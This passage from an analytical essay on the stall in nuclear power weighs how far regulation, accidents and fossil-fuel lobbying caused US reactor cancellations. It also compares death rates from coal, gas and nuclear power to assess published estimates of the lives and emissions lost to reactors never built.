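The later cancellations show that after 1979 utilities had strong reasons to abandon plants on which they had already spent a lot of money. The accident was probably one of them. In response, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and required approved evacuation plans. But interest rates peaked in the same years, and utilities still had far more capacity than they needed. Some shift towards cancelling half-built plants would also have happened without an accident. A utility that has ordered too many plants first cancels those it hasn't started building, because that costs little, and cancels half-built ones only if it still has too many.

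Poberejsky and Gex also estimate that without the accident, the United States could have had 200 more reactors today. Their method, synthetic control, combines other countries into an artificial "United States" that matches the real one before 1979, then compares the two afterwards. Their estimate therefore includes the effects of anything else that affected the United States more than those countries after 1979, such as the opening of its electricity market. The accident could have stopped at most 42 of the reactors then under construction. Nearly all the rest would have had to come from projects nobody had started, at a time when utilities were cancelling their recent orders.

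Koomey and Hultman conclude that slow demand, high interest rates and the industry's other problems together mattered more than the accident. They are probably right about new orders. For the 42 reactors that utilities abandoned during construction, the evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of the accident from the effects of high interest rates and surplus capacity.

### Do costs rise everywhere?

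Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, conclude that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". This matters because American regulators are less to blame if reactors become more expensive wherever people build them. They collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in some they fell for a time.

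Their main example is South Korea, where overnight costs fell by half between the first reactor, in 1971, and the most recent ones. South Korea began by importing large reactors that other countries had already developed, and one company designs, builds and runs all its plants.

Critics doubt these figures. Koomey and colleagues point out that South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs have clearly fallen since the 1970s, and that its numbers came from the Korean nuclear utility and were not independently audited. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, note that the original paper gives the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places. The country had only 24 in 2014, so some of the reported costs may be estimates for unfinished plants.

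Gilbert and colleagues also object to leaving out interest, which by the paper's own figures averages 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor. In their own sample of 180 reactors, more than 97% went over budget. The average overrun was 117%, compared with 71% for dams, 13% for coal, gas and similar plants, 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar.

In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) answer that their critics confuse the trend in actual costs with the gap between a plant's estimated and final cost. They are right on this point, since a company that always spends twice its budget can still build each plant for less than the one before. But overruns discourage lenders and utilities, so they could have helped cause the stall even in a country where costs were not rising.

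The French government strongly supported nuclear power, and protesters in France had little success. Even so, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, a comment in *Nature*, that French construction costs at least doubled between the 1960s and the 2000s, while American costs rose about tenfold. They attribute the French increase to the country's decision, around the 1980s, to replace a proven American design with its own. The actual French costs may be higher, since Koomey and colleagues say that the official figures omit €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs.

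If France shows roughly what happens without American-style opposition, then other causes doubled the cost, and factors specific to the United States multiplied it by a further five. These could include regulation and the large number of separate utilities, each with its own plans and contractors. France had safety regulators too, so caution may have caused some of the doubling there.

China has since become a second example of falling costs. Liu and colleagues found that China's reactor construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since, while its fleet grew to 58 reactors by 2024. They attribute this mainly to the gradual replacement of imports. Chinese companies began with simple parts and civil engineering, then moved on to complex components such as reactor cores. Some Chinese-made parts cost half as much as imported ones. State-owned nuclear companies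 also get cheap loans and stable electricity prices, and they usually finish a reactor in five or six years.

After Fukushima, China added advanced safety features, and costs stayed largely stable. This suggests that demanding safety standards don't have to make costs soar, at least if the rules are stable and the builders experienced. But replacing imports saves money only once, and Gilbert and colleagues mention doubts about the reliability of information on China's programme. China also has cheap loans, which a change in safety rules would not give a private American utility.

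Lovering and colleagues are probably right that rising costs are not inherent to the technology. But South Korea and China both had strong government support, a few standard designs, and steady orders. Weibezahn, Steigerwald and colleagues conclude in *Perspectives on nuclear power* (2026) that large nuclear programmes between 1945 and 2000 were feasible mainly with strong state intervention. The United States lacked many of these conditions, so looser rules alone might not have lowered its costs to South Korea's level.

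### Fossil-fuel money and nuclear politics

Some of the opposition to reactors came from their competitors. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) studied whether coal and oil interests exploited the fear that followed Chernobyl.

For the United States, they matched campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies with votes in Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. They compared each member with that member's own record, to rule out that companies simply gave to people who had always opposed reactors. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no more likely to vote against nuclear power. After Chernobyl they were more likely to, mainly on close votes, in which 40% to 60% of members voted yes.

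Donations from fossil-fuel companies also rose by about 40%, relative to those from other firms, in the election cycle of the accident. This figure is less solid than it sounds, because most of the rise came from companies that had not been giving. The share that gave anything rose by about four percentage points, with no clear change in how much each donor gave. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, which gave oil companies other reasons to seek support in Congress.

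Similarly, newspapers that relied more on fossil-fuel advertising before Chernobyl published more anti-nuclear articles after it, although fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertisements. A newspaper with twice the share of such advertising increased its anti-nuclear articles by about 20% more.

In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government wanted nuclear power partly to depend less on coal miners, whose unions sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, these members gave more anti-nuclear speeches relative to other members, by about one speech each every eight months. That was a large increase, since the average member gave one about every four years. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase, and the miners' members did not start speaking more about health in general. They were therefore more likely to be defending coal than to have become more worried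 about safety. But Parliament rarely voted on nuclear matters, so the speeches may have had little effect.

This lobbying cannot have started the American stall, since utilities had placed their last order eight years before Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues count operating reactors, and that number kept rising in the 1980s as utilities finished old projects. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, overstates this pattern in saying that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States. Fossil-fuel interests had also opposed reactors earlier. The coal industry funded a lobby group in the 1960s that fought federal support for nuclear power, and in 1970 the head of an oil company gave $200,000 to the anti-nuclear group Friends of the Earth. Nobody has measured how much difference any of this made.

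Lobbying may have mattered more in other countries. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, found that nuclear growth slowed more after Chernobyl in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Lobbying by coal and oil companies could explain this, but countries with a lot of coal also have less reason to build reactors because they have a cheap alternative.

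Whether such a stall counts as caution depends on why one asks. The motive makes no difference to the harm from reactors that were never built, but it matters a great deal for learning how to judge a risky technology. Better estimates of risk might change the mind of a frightened voter, but not of a coal company protecting its sales. Marginal Revolution dismisses the lobbying as "just how democracy works".

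Opposition from competing industries is best counted as caution when it worked by using public fear, as it seems to have done in Congress after Chernobyl. Donations were not linked to votes until after the accident, so money alone was apparently not enough. Opposition to subsidies for a competitor, like the coal lobby's in the 1960s, is ordinary business rivalry and shouldn't be counted as caution.

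### How much of the stall was due to caution

Nobody can measure caution's share of the stall exactly, but the cancellation figures give a rough range for the United States. The low estimate relies on the reasons utilities gave. They named rules or licensing as one cause of 37 cancellations out of 100. If we attribute half of each of these to caution, along with all of the six plants that states refused, its share is about 25%. Some of those refusals were for lack of demand, and some of the 37 cancellations had more than two causes, so 20% is a safer low estimate.

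For a high estimate, suppose that caution explains everything except slow demand, which contributed to about half the cancellations. If caution gets half the blame for those and all the blame for the rest, its share is:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 75%

This assigns no share of the stall to interest rates, unfinished designs or bad management, although there is good evidence that all three contributed. Subtracting 15 percentage points for them leaves 60%.

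Caution therefore probably caused between 20% and 60% of the American cancellations. The counts come from the utilities, but the equal division of blame and the 15 points are judgements, and someone who trusts the utilities less could reasonably judge differently. The range covers all caution, including rules that were worth their cost.

The range is little more than a guess for the reactors that nobody ordered after 1978. Utilities didn't have to explain why they ordered no reactors, and cheap gas might have undercut many of those reactors anyway. The American range also doesn't apply to Italy and Germany, where caution accounts for nearly all the closures.

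## Deaths per unit of electricity from coal, gas and nuclear power

To estimate how many lives the missing reactors would have saved, researchers multiply the electricity those reactors would have generated by the difference between two death rates:

deaths avoided = electricity × (death rate of the fuel burned instead − death rate of nuclear power)

Kharecha and Hansen's *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* uses rates of 28.67 deaths per TWh for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power. A large reactor generates about 8 TWh a year, so by these rates it saves about 230 lives a year if it replaces coal and about 22 if it replaces gas. The rates are much less certain than their decimal places suggest.

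### How researchers count deaths from coal

Coal kills mainly through fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and small enough to get deep into the lungs. Some come straight out of the chimney, but most form in the air from sulphur dioxide, a gas that burning coal gives off. Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, estimated how many older Americans these particles killed between 1999 and 2020. They worked in five steps:

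1. They collected the sulphur dioxide emissions of 480 coal-fired power plants.
2. They used a computer model, with the weather of each date, to trace where the wind carried the pollution from each plant.
3. They calculated the concentration of coal particles in each ZIP code, or postal area. The average fell from 2.34 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1999 to 0.07 in 2020.
4. They compared these concentrations with death records from Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over. This gave them an exposure-response curve, which shows how the death rate rises with the concentration. Each extra microgram went with a death rate about 1.25% higher.
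5. They used the curve to calculate how many fewer people would have died if the air had contained no coal particles.

The last step is simple arithmetic. At a concentration of c micrograms, the death rate is 1.0125^c times what it would be without coal particles. At the 1999 average, that is 1.0125^2.34 ≈ 1.0295. Out of every 1,000 deaths among older people, the number due to coal is then:

1,000 × (1 − 1/1.0295) ≈ 29

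At the 2020 average, it is about one in 1,000. Henneman and colleagues added up the deaths across all ZIP codes and years and got 460,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 420,000 to 500,000.

Nobody can say which 29 people in the thousand died of coal, because the heart and lung diseases that particles make more common also kill people who breathe clean air. The 29 are statistical deaths, the difference between the number of people who died and the number the curve predicts for cleaner air. A death rate also doesn't show how much earlier people died, because it counts a firefighter of 25 and a hospital patient of 85 as one death each. To measure that, researchers have to estimate life-years, the years of life lost.

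The exposure-response curve is the step most open to doubt, because people who live downwind of coal plants may be less healthy for other reasons. Henneman and colleagues adjusted for many of these, but they calculate that a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with a 12.5% increase in both coal exposure and the death rate, which is a fairly modest association. A second test found that death rates fell more where coal pollution fell more. This is more reassuring, because constant differences between places can't explain it.

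The total also depends on the model. It is 200,000 to 240,000 deaths if coal particles are no more harmful than other fine particles, as earlier researchers assumed. When Henneman and colleagues adjusted their exposure estimates to match measured sulphate in the air, they got 790,000. A more detailed model of the atmosphere gave 20,000 deaths for 2006, compared with 35,000 in the main analysis, though the two nearly agreed for 2011. The real uncertainty is therefore much wider than the published confidence interval, but even the lowest total is very large.

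### Rates for different places and decades

The most widely used death rates come from Markandya and Wilkinson's *Electricity generation and health* (2007), which is based on European studies of power plants. They counted deaths at every stage, including mining and transport, but long-term effects of pollution make up 88% to 99% of the total, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Hypothetical number of deaths from energy production* (2026). Kharecha and Hansen used Markandya and Wilkinson's rates. For coal, they averaged the rates for hard coal (24.6) and lignite, a softer and dirtier coal (32.7).

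Lang used higher rates, which he took from the technology blogger Brian Wang. The website Our World in Data keeps Markandya and Wilkinson's rates for fossil fuels but calculates its own for nuclear power, as it explains in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*

| Deaths per TWh | Coal | Gas | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharecha and Hansen, European rates | 28.67 (7.15 to 114) | 2.82 (0.7 to 11.2) | 0.074 (no range given) |
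| Kharecha and Hansen, Chinese coal | 77 (19 to 308) | – | – |
| Wang, as used by Lang | 60 | 4 | – |
| Our World in Data | 24.6 | 2.8 | 0.03 |

The ranges in the first row are 95% confidence intervals, running from a quarter of the central rate to four times it. Kharecha and Hansen had no published range for China, so they assumed the same factor of four. All the fossil-fuel rates leave out deaths from climate change. They also leave out illness, and Kharecha and Hansen report that coal and gas cause about ten serious illnesses for every death.

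Much of the variation between places comes from how much pollution the plants emit and how many people breathe it. Henneman and colleagues estimate that the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania killed an average of 640 older people a year before 2008. In 2009 and 2010 its owners installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, and the number fell to 80. Chinese plants tend to be closer to cities than European ones, so the same amount of smoke reaches more people. Markandya, Armstrong and colleagues (2009) found that cleaner electricity would prevent the most deaths from fine particles in India and the fewest in the European Union.

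Because plants get cleaner, a death rate from one decade can be badly wrong for another. American coal plants generated roughly 17,700 TWh from 1999 to 2007, and Henneman and colleagues attribute 390,000 deaths to those years, or 22 per TWh. In 2020, the plants generated about 770 TWh and killed 1,600 people, or about 2 per TWh. The true fall may be less steep, since the model seems to overstate the decline in exposure. The 2020 figure also covers only people aged 65 and over and leaves out mining, so it doesn't show that American coal is now safer than gas.

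Using the older rate for a reactor that closed in 2020 could therefore overstate the deaths from replacing it with coal by a factor of about ten. Many of the reactors that were never built would have started up in the 1980s, when many coal plants had no scrubbers, so using a rate for modern coal plants would understate the lives those reactors could have saved.

The European rates are probably too low for the world as a whole. Multiplied by the electricity generated in 2021, they give 280,000 deaths a year from coal, oil and gas plants. Our World in Data compares this with newer research on air pollution, which implies between 1.1 and 2.55 million. That is four to nine times as many, so the worldwide rate for coal could be between 93 and 224. The calculation is rough because it multiplies the rates for all three fuels by the same factor and relies on an estimate of how much of the world's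 air pollution comes from power plants. Our World in Data's chart of these figures, *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020), still used the 2007 rates for fossil fuels in May 2026.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear death rates are based on much smaller numbers and a different kind of evidence. The rate of 0.074 is partly theoretical because Markandya and Wilkinson calculated deaths from radiation with the linear no-threshold model. About a quarter of the rate comes from accidents at work. Our World in Data instead counts the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima and divides them by all the nuclear electricity the world generated between 1965 and 2021.

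The lowest toll for Chernobyl includes only deaths that scientists can firmly link to radiation. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation, put these at 43 by 2006, according to Kharecha and Hansen. Twenty-eight were plant staff and emergency workers who died of radiation sickness, and 15 had thyroid cancer. Two more workers died in the explosion.

The thyroid cancers came mostly from milk. Radioactive iodine settled on pastures, cows ate the grass, and the Soviet authorities were slow to warn people. By 2015, doctors had diagnosed 19,233 thyroid cancers among people in the affected regions who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. UNSCEAR attributes about a quarter of them, some 4,800, to radiation. Between 2% and 8% of patients die of this cancer, so those 4,800 cases could eventually kill between 96 and 385 people, as Our World in Data's *What was the death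 toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* explains. The site estimates the whole toll at 300 to 500, and uses 433 to calculate its death rate. The 433 deaths include 19 survivors of radiation sickness who died later, most of them from causes probably unrelated to radiation.

Higher estimates use the linear no-threshold model to add cancers among people who received small doses. In 2005 the World Health Organization projected up to 4,000 deaths, nearly all from future cancers, among about 600,000 emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. Other researchers included the rest of Europe, where doses were smaller but far more people received them, and projected 16,000 to 60,000 deaths.

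No study could confirm even the 4,000 deaths, because they would add only about 3% to the roughly 120,000 cancer deaths expected in that group anyway. UNSCEAR considers it inappropriate to project deaths by adding up tiny doses across very large populations. But an effect too small to detect can still be real, and the evidence from nuclear workers makes a toll in the thousands plausible.

It would be inconsistent to dismiss all these projected deaths and accept every death in the coal studies, because Henneman and colleagues also assume that no level of pollution is safe. Their evidence is stronger, though, because they saw death rates rise across the range of concentrations that Americans breathed. Most of the deaths in the highest Chernobyl projections would come from doses too small for any study to test.

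At Fukushima, the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a worker who had lung cancer. More than 160,000 people left the area, and many spent months in crowded gyms and schools. Gapminder's *Fear of nuclear* cites a study finding that 61 very old and critically ill people died during the hasty evacuation. Others died later from stress, the loss of nursing care and disrupted hospitals. By September 2020, the official count of deaths from the evacuation had reached 2,313. Some of these people might have died anyway, because the earthquake and tsunami had disrupted the same region.

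These evacuation deaths belong in the nuclear total, because nobody would have evacuated without the accident. They make up 84% of the deaths in Our World in Data's nuclear rate. Nobody knows how many people radiation would have killed if everyone had stayed, but many researchers doubt that such a large evacuation was necessary.

### Studies of cancer near American plants

Two recent studies suggest a far higher toll from reactors that never had an accident. *Residential proximity to nuclear power plants and cancer incidence in Massachusetts* (Alwadi, Evans and colleagues, 2025) linked 20,618 cancer cases between 2000 and 2018 to living near a plant. *National analysis of cancer mortality and proximity to nuclear power plants* (Alwadi, Alahmad and colleagues, 2026) attributed 115,586 cancer deaths nationwide to proximity over the same years, with a confidence interval of 56,964 to 173,326.

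The national study scored each county by its closeness to nuclear plants. The score is the sum of one divided by the distance in kilometres for every plant within 200 km of the county's centre, so a county 50 km from one plant and 100 km from another scores 1/50 + 1/100 = 0.03. The study tested whether counties with higher scores had more cancer deaths, after adjusting for income, education, race, smoking, body weight, population density and other factors.

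American reactors generate about 780 TWh a year, or 14,800 TWh over the 19 years of the study. If the plants caused these deaths, the rate would be 7.8 per TWh, which is more than a hundred times Kharecha and Hansen's figure and higher than the usual rate for gas.

The study never measured radiation, however. Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering programme at Kansas State University, complained that the researchers had not done even a rough check of whether their result was plausible, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear power plant proximity study sparks controversy* (2026). At the NRC's rate of one cancer death per 2,000 person-rem, the deaths in the study would require:

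115,586 × 2,000 ≈ 231 million person-rem

That is about 12 million person-rem a year, or 40 millirem for each of 300 million Americans. This is the same dose as eleven coast-to-coast flights, and well above the 25 millirem at which the NRC's proposed rule would require a plant to act. Yet Tilson and Stein (2026) point out in *Things that Apparently Cause Cancer* that most monitored workers inside the plants receive no measurable dose.

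The pattern of deaths doesn't look like the effect of radiation either. Amy Berrington, a cancer epidemiologist, notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study of cancer mortality* that radiation usually does more harm to people exposed when young, but the study found the strongest effects in older people. She was also surprised that the researchers had combined all types of cancer, since some are much more sensitive to radiation than others.

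A more likely explanation is that counties near reactors differ from other counties in ways the studies did not adjust for. The American Nuclear Society argues that utilities built reactors close to cities and heavy industry, where people also breathe more pollution from other sources. The national study's published adjustments do not include air pollution, although the Massachusetts study did adjust for fine particles. Richard Wakeford, a radiation epidemiologist at the University of Manchester, recalls an earlier comparison of American counties in which radon, a radioactive gas, seemed to protect people from lung cancer because the researchers had not accounted properly for smoking.

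Tilson and Stein, who write for the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, tried the method on other landmarks. It attributed 2.2 million cancer deaths to Costco warehouses, 1.59 million to private colleges and 944,769 to major league baseball fields. They had to reconstruct part of the method by trial and error, so their exact numbers may be off. But if almost any landmark seems to cause cancer, the results probably reflect something about the places where people build.

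Alwadi replies, in an article from Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, that the same association appears in both ZIP codes and counties, and that risk declines with distance in both. This shows that the association doesn't result from how the researchers divided the map, but not that radiation is the cause, because pollution from nearby industry could produce the same pattern.

An older German study, which is harder to dismiss, found that children under five who lived within 5 km of a nuclear plant were 2.2 times as likely to get leukaemia as those who lived further away. Large national studies in the United States, Britain and Canada have found no consistent link between cancer and living near a plant. Childhood leukaemia is rare, so even if the German plants caused these cases, the cases would add little to nuclear power's death rate per TWh.

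### Whether the highest toll changes the ranking

The world's reactors generated 96,876 TWh between 1965 and 2021. The table divides each accident toll by that output, except in the last row, which uses only American output. Every toll includes Fukushima's 2,314 deaths.

| Nuclear deaths counted | Total | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl at 433 | 2,747 | 0.03 |
| Chernobyl at 4,000 | 6,314 | 0.07 |
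| Chernobyl at 60,000 | 62,314 | 0.64 |
| Cancer near American plants, if the plants caused it | 115,586 | 7.8 |

Even with the highest estimate of Chernobyl deaths, nuclear power has less than a quarter of the death rate of gas and about a fortieth of that of coal. The two accidents would have had to kill about 273,000 people for nuclear power to match gas, and 2.4 million for it to match hard coal. Nuclear power and gas have about the same death rate only if one combines the highest Chernobyl toll with the lowest rate for gas, 0.7.

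The dose calculation makes it very unlikely that radiation from the plants caused more than a tiny fraction of the deaths implied by the cancer studies. If the studies were right, reactors would cause 7.8 deaths per TWh, making them more dangerous than gas plants but still safer than American coal plants were in the early 2000s.

A rate that depends on rare accidents can also change suddenly. Hydropower has killed 1.3 people per TWh since 1965, nearly all of them in the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao dam, which killed about 171,000. Without that accident, the rate would be 0.04. A single accident worse than Chernobyl could make the nuclear rate jump too.

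Supporters of nuclear power sometimes compare Chernobyl with a coal plant. In *What if Chernobyl had been a coal-burning power plant?*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2026) imagine that the Soviet Union had built a coal plant of the same size. They calculate that it would have killed between 33,728 and 106,002 people by 2023, far more than the 50 to 5,000 deaths they attribute to the real accident. Their coal plant's output includes that of two reactors that were only planned in 1986. Without them, the low estimate falls to about 24,000. That is still well above 5,000, but if Chernobyl eventually kills 60,000 people, only the estimate based on Chinese coal is clearly higher.

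The estimated number of lives lost to the stall depends much more on which fuel nuclear power would have replaced than on the death toll assumed for Chernobyl. Raising that toll from 433 to 60,000 reduces the estimated lives a reactor saves by about 0.6 per TWh. Assuming that the reactor would have replaced gas instead of coal reduces the estimate by about 26 per TWh.

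## Estimates of deaths and emissions from reactors never built

Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, along with greenhouse gas emissions equal to 64 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) of carbon dioxide. The death figure, the number people quote most often in this debate, is an estimate of how many more people would have died without any nuclear power. It covers only reactors that ran, though people sometimes cite it as the death toll of the stall.

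The harm from the stall is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much electricity the missing reactors would have generated. Published totals range from about 1 million deaths to the equivalent of 32 million. Most of that gap comes from differences in the death rates researchers used, and much less from how many reactors they thought were missing.

### The reactors that ran

Kharecha and Hansen imagined that fossil-fuel plants had generated all the electricity that reactors produced in each country and year. They replaced each of the world's 441 reactors with coal if it generated more than 65% of its maximum output, and with gas otherwise. Worldwide, the replacement was about 95% coal and 5% gas.

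The result is easy to reconstruct. They calculated that nuclear power itself caused 4,900 deaths, which at their rate of 0.074 per TWh corresponds to about 66,000 TWh of electricity. The average death rate of the fuels that replace it is:

0.95 × 28.67 + 0.05 × 2.82 ≈ 27.4 deaths per TWh

Subtracting the nuclear rate leaves 27.3, and 66,000 × 27.3 ≈ 1.8 million. The small remaining difference is probably there because they calculated each country separately.

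The emissions work the same way. Coal emits about 1.045 million tonnes per TWh, gas 0.602 and nuclear power 0.065, mostly from building plants and producing fuel:

66,000 × (0.95 × 1.045 + 0.05 × 0.602 − 0.065) ≈ 63,000 million tonnes, or 63 Gt

The total for deaths is less reliable than the total for emissions. The death rates for coal and gas could be four times higher or lower, so the total of 1.84 million could be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 7 million. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented between 19,000 and 300,000 deaths and between 2.4 and 2.8 Gt of emissions a year from 2000 to 2009. Deaths are harder to estimate because the number of people killed by burning a tonne of coal varies greatly from place to place, while the amount of carbon dioxide released is much the same.

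They give several reasons for choosing coal. Coal plants resemble nuclear plants in size, cost and hours of operation. Most reactors date from before 1990, and the efficient gas plants that could have done the same job arrived only in the early 1990s. Coal was also cheap and plentiful. They wrote in State of the Planet (2013), Columbia University's climate news site, that fossil fuels would almost certainly have supplied the energy if nuclear power had never existed.

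That is a reasonable assumption for most of the period, but 95% coal is probably too high. Kharecha and Hansen leave out oil, which generated a good deal of electricity in the 1970s. The Energy Information Administration expected many of the cancelled American reactors to replace mainly oil and gas.

Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013), in *Comment on "Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions"*, argued that energy efficiency and renewable sources could cut emissions more in the near term, and that nuclear power saves lives only at high cost and with a greater risk of spreading nuclear weapons. They also accused Kharecha and Hansen of picking the worst estimates of deaths from coal.

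In *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) said that they had used average rates, given the ranges and counted every stage of fuel production. They denied having presented nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels. They also argued that sources of electricity aren't simply interchangeable, and that the best replacement for coal plants, which run day and night, is a source that can do the same.

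Kharecha and Hansen are right about the death rates. Their rate for coal is the central estimate for Europe, and newer research suggests that the worldwide rate is higher. The argument about renewables also has little bearing on the past, because renewables other than hydropower supplied only 2% of the world's electricity even in the 2000s. Efficiency is a better objection, since people might have used less electricity without reactors. Kharecha and Hansen left out any deaths from weapons proliferation because they saw no meaningful way to estimate them, so the 1.84 million figure covers only pollution and accidents.

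For 2010 to 2050, they were more careful about which fuel nuclear power would replace, and calculated two extremes. With slow growth, nuclear power would prevent 4.39 million deaths if it replaced coal, but only 420,000 if it replaced gas. They call even these figures upper limits, because renewables could also replace some of the fossil fuel. Estimates of the stall's effects need the same caution, since many of the missing reactors would have run in years when a utility could choose gas, wind or solar.

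### Lang's two projections

Lang did estimate the cost of the stall, for the whole world. He projected the growth of nuclear power in two ways.

In the linear case, the world keeps adding nuclear capacity from 1985 to 2015 at the 1984–1986 average of 30 GW a year. Subtracting the reactors that really closed gives 1,096 GW in 2015, compared with an actual 383 GW.

The accelerating case assumes that growth keeps speeding up. Lang fitted a curve to the capacity that began construction between 1960 and 1976 and extended it to 2015. He assumed that each reactor took five years to build, about the average for the first thirty. This gives 2,366 GW in 2015, more than six times the actual capacity.

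To turn capacity into electricity, he scaled up each year's real nuclear output. In the linear case, the world has 2.86 times as much capacity in 2015 as it really had, so he assumed 2.86 times as much nuclear electricity. Over three decades, the extra comes to 69,315 TWh, which happens to be about as much as all reactors generated from 1971 to 2009. Lang assumed that all of it replaced coal, at 60 deaths per TWh:

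69,315 × 60 ≈ 4.2 million deaths

At one point the text says 4.5 million, but the paper's own table and conclusion give 4.2 million. The prevented emissions are 69 Gt.

The accelerating case produces 186,067 TWh, enough to replace all coal-fired electricity by 2000. The rest replaces gas, which causes 4 deaths per TWh. Lang's totals of 9.5 million deaths and 174 Gt of emissions imply that about 156,000 TWh replaced coal and 30,000 TWh replaced gas.

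The death toll changes a great deal with the rate. For the 69,315 TWh of the linear case, the rates in the previous section give:

- **Gas, European rate (2.82):** 0.2 million deaths
- **Coal, European rate (28.67):** 2.0 million
- **Coal, Lang's rate (60):** 4.2 million
- **Coal, Chinese rate (77):** 5.3 million
- **Coal, newer worldwide estimates (93 to 224):** 6.4 to 15.5 million

Lang took the rate of 60 deaths per TWh for coal from a blog post, a weak source for the most important number in the calculation. But he reasonably argues that the rate may be too low, because coal plants were dirtier in the 1980s than when the blogger made the estimate, and the missing reactors would have replaced some of the oldest plants. He also cites a study that found 99 deaths per TWh in India from only three pollutants. The rate of 60 is therefore plausible for coal worldwide. The assumption that every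 unit of nuclear electricity would have replaced coal is more doubtful.

The growth rates are also open to question. The cautious-sounding linear case assumes that the industry would have kept adding plants at the pace of its busiest years for three decades, although construction starts had been falling since 1976. The gap between the actual and projected fleets widens every year, so roughly three quarters of the missing electricity falls after 2000, when the projection is least certain.

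The accelerating case requires much more nuclear power, with reactors generating 66% of the world's electricity in 2015. Lang points out that France got 77% of its electricity from reactors between 1989 and 2015, so such a share is technically possible. He also notes that his curve gives 1,152 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, within the range of 913 to 1,722 GW that forecasters expected in the 1970s. But those forecasters expected demand for electricity to grow much faster than it did. Lang calls the replacement of all coal and most gas "an unlikely scenario".

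Costs are another test. Lang argues that construction would have kept accelerating if reactors had kept getting cheaper. Before costs turned upwards, at about 32 GW of cumulative capacity, American costs were falling by 23% with each doubling. The accelerating case has builders starting 2,941 GW by 2015, which is about 6.5 more doublings:

0.77^6.5 ≈ 0.18

The cost of an American reactor would then have dropped from a little under $1,000 per kilowatt to $177, in 2010 dollars. The actual cost in 2015 was $3,881. Lang sees no physical or technical reason this could not have happened, and compares it with the falling costs of solar panels and air travel.

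However, reactor costs would probably have stopped falling at some point even with no additional caution about nuclear power. According to his own notes, American coal plants also stopped getting cheaper in the late 1960s, and their costs then rose, though by less than a factor of two. Fear of meltdowns can't explain that rise, because coal plants can't melt down. Some of the increase came from pollution controls, but some came from more expensive labour and materials, which would have affected reactors too.

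Lang says his paper does not study the causes of the stall, but he names public concern about safety and the political response to it as a likely cause. He offers no evidence of how much it contributed.

### The United States without Three Mile Island

Poberejsky and Gex study how one accident affected nuclear power in the United States. Their comparison with other countries suggests that without the accident, the United States would have had 284 reactors in 2020 instead of 96. They also make the more unusual claim that new reactors would have become about three times as powerful.

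The average new reactor grew from about 100 megawatts (MW) in 1960 to 1,000 MW, or 1 GW, in 1980, and then more or less stopped growing. Poberejsky and Gex think the accident discouraged research, and they use patents to estimate what was lost:

1. They sorted nuclear patents by subject. After 1979, patents for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" fell off much more sharply than the others.
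2. They used the other subjects to project how many there would have been without the accident. By 2020 the total would have been 495 instead of 156.
3. They compared patents with reactor sizes over 65 years. Each additional patent in this subject in a given year went with new reactors that were about 7 MW larger.
4. They applied this relation to the missing patents and got new reactors of about 4,000 MW by 2020, compared with 1,250 MW today.

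This is weak evidence. Two things that rise together before 1979 and level off afterwards will be correlated whether or not one causes the other, and Poberejsky and Gex acknowledge that the causal effect is extremely hard to model. Patents in the separate category for nuclear reactors showed no clear relation to reactor size. Reactors also stopped getting larger in other countries, including some that kept building them. The American regulator had already limited the size of new reactors six years before the accident.

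The paper also gives results for building more reactors of the usual size. Both versions keep total electricity generation unchanged and assume that nuclear power replaces the fuels that emit the most carbon dioxide first, starting with oil, then coal, then gas. From 1979 to 2020, the additional reactors would have prevented 31 Gt of emissions and 1.23 million deaths. If the reactors were also larger, the totals would rise to about 57 Gt and 2.26 million deaths, which the paper's summary gives as 55 Gt and 2.3 million.

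They calculate deaths from carbon dioxide, although carbon dioxide is not what kills people who breathe the smoke. They start from an estimate by the Environmental Protection Agency that a proposed rule would avoid 617 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2042 and prevent about 1,300 deaths a year. From this they derive 40 deaths per million tonnes, apparently by counting 1,300 deaths in each of about 19 years:

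1,300 × 19 ÷ 617 ≈ 40

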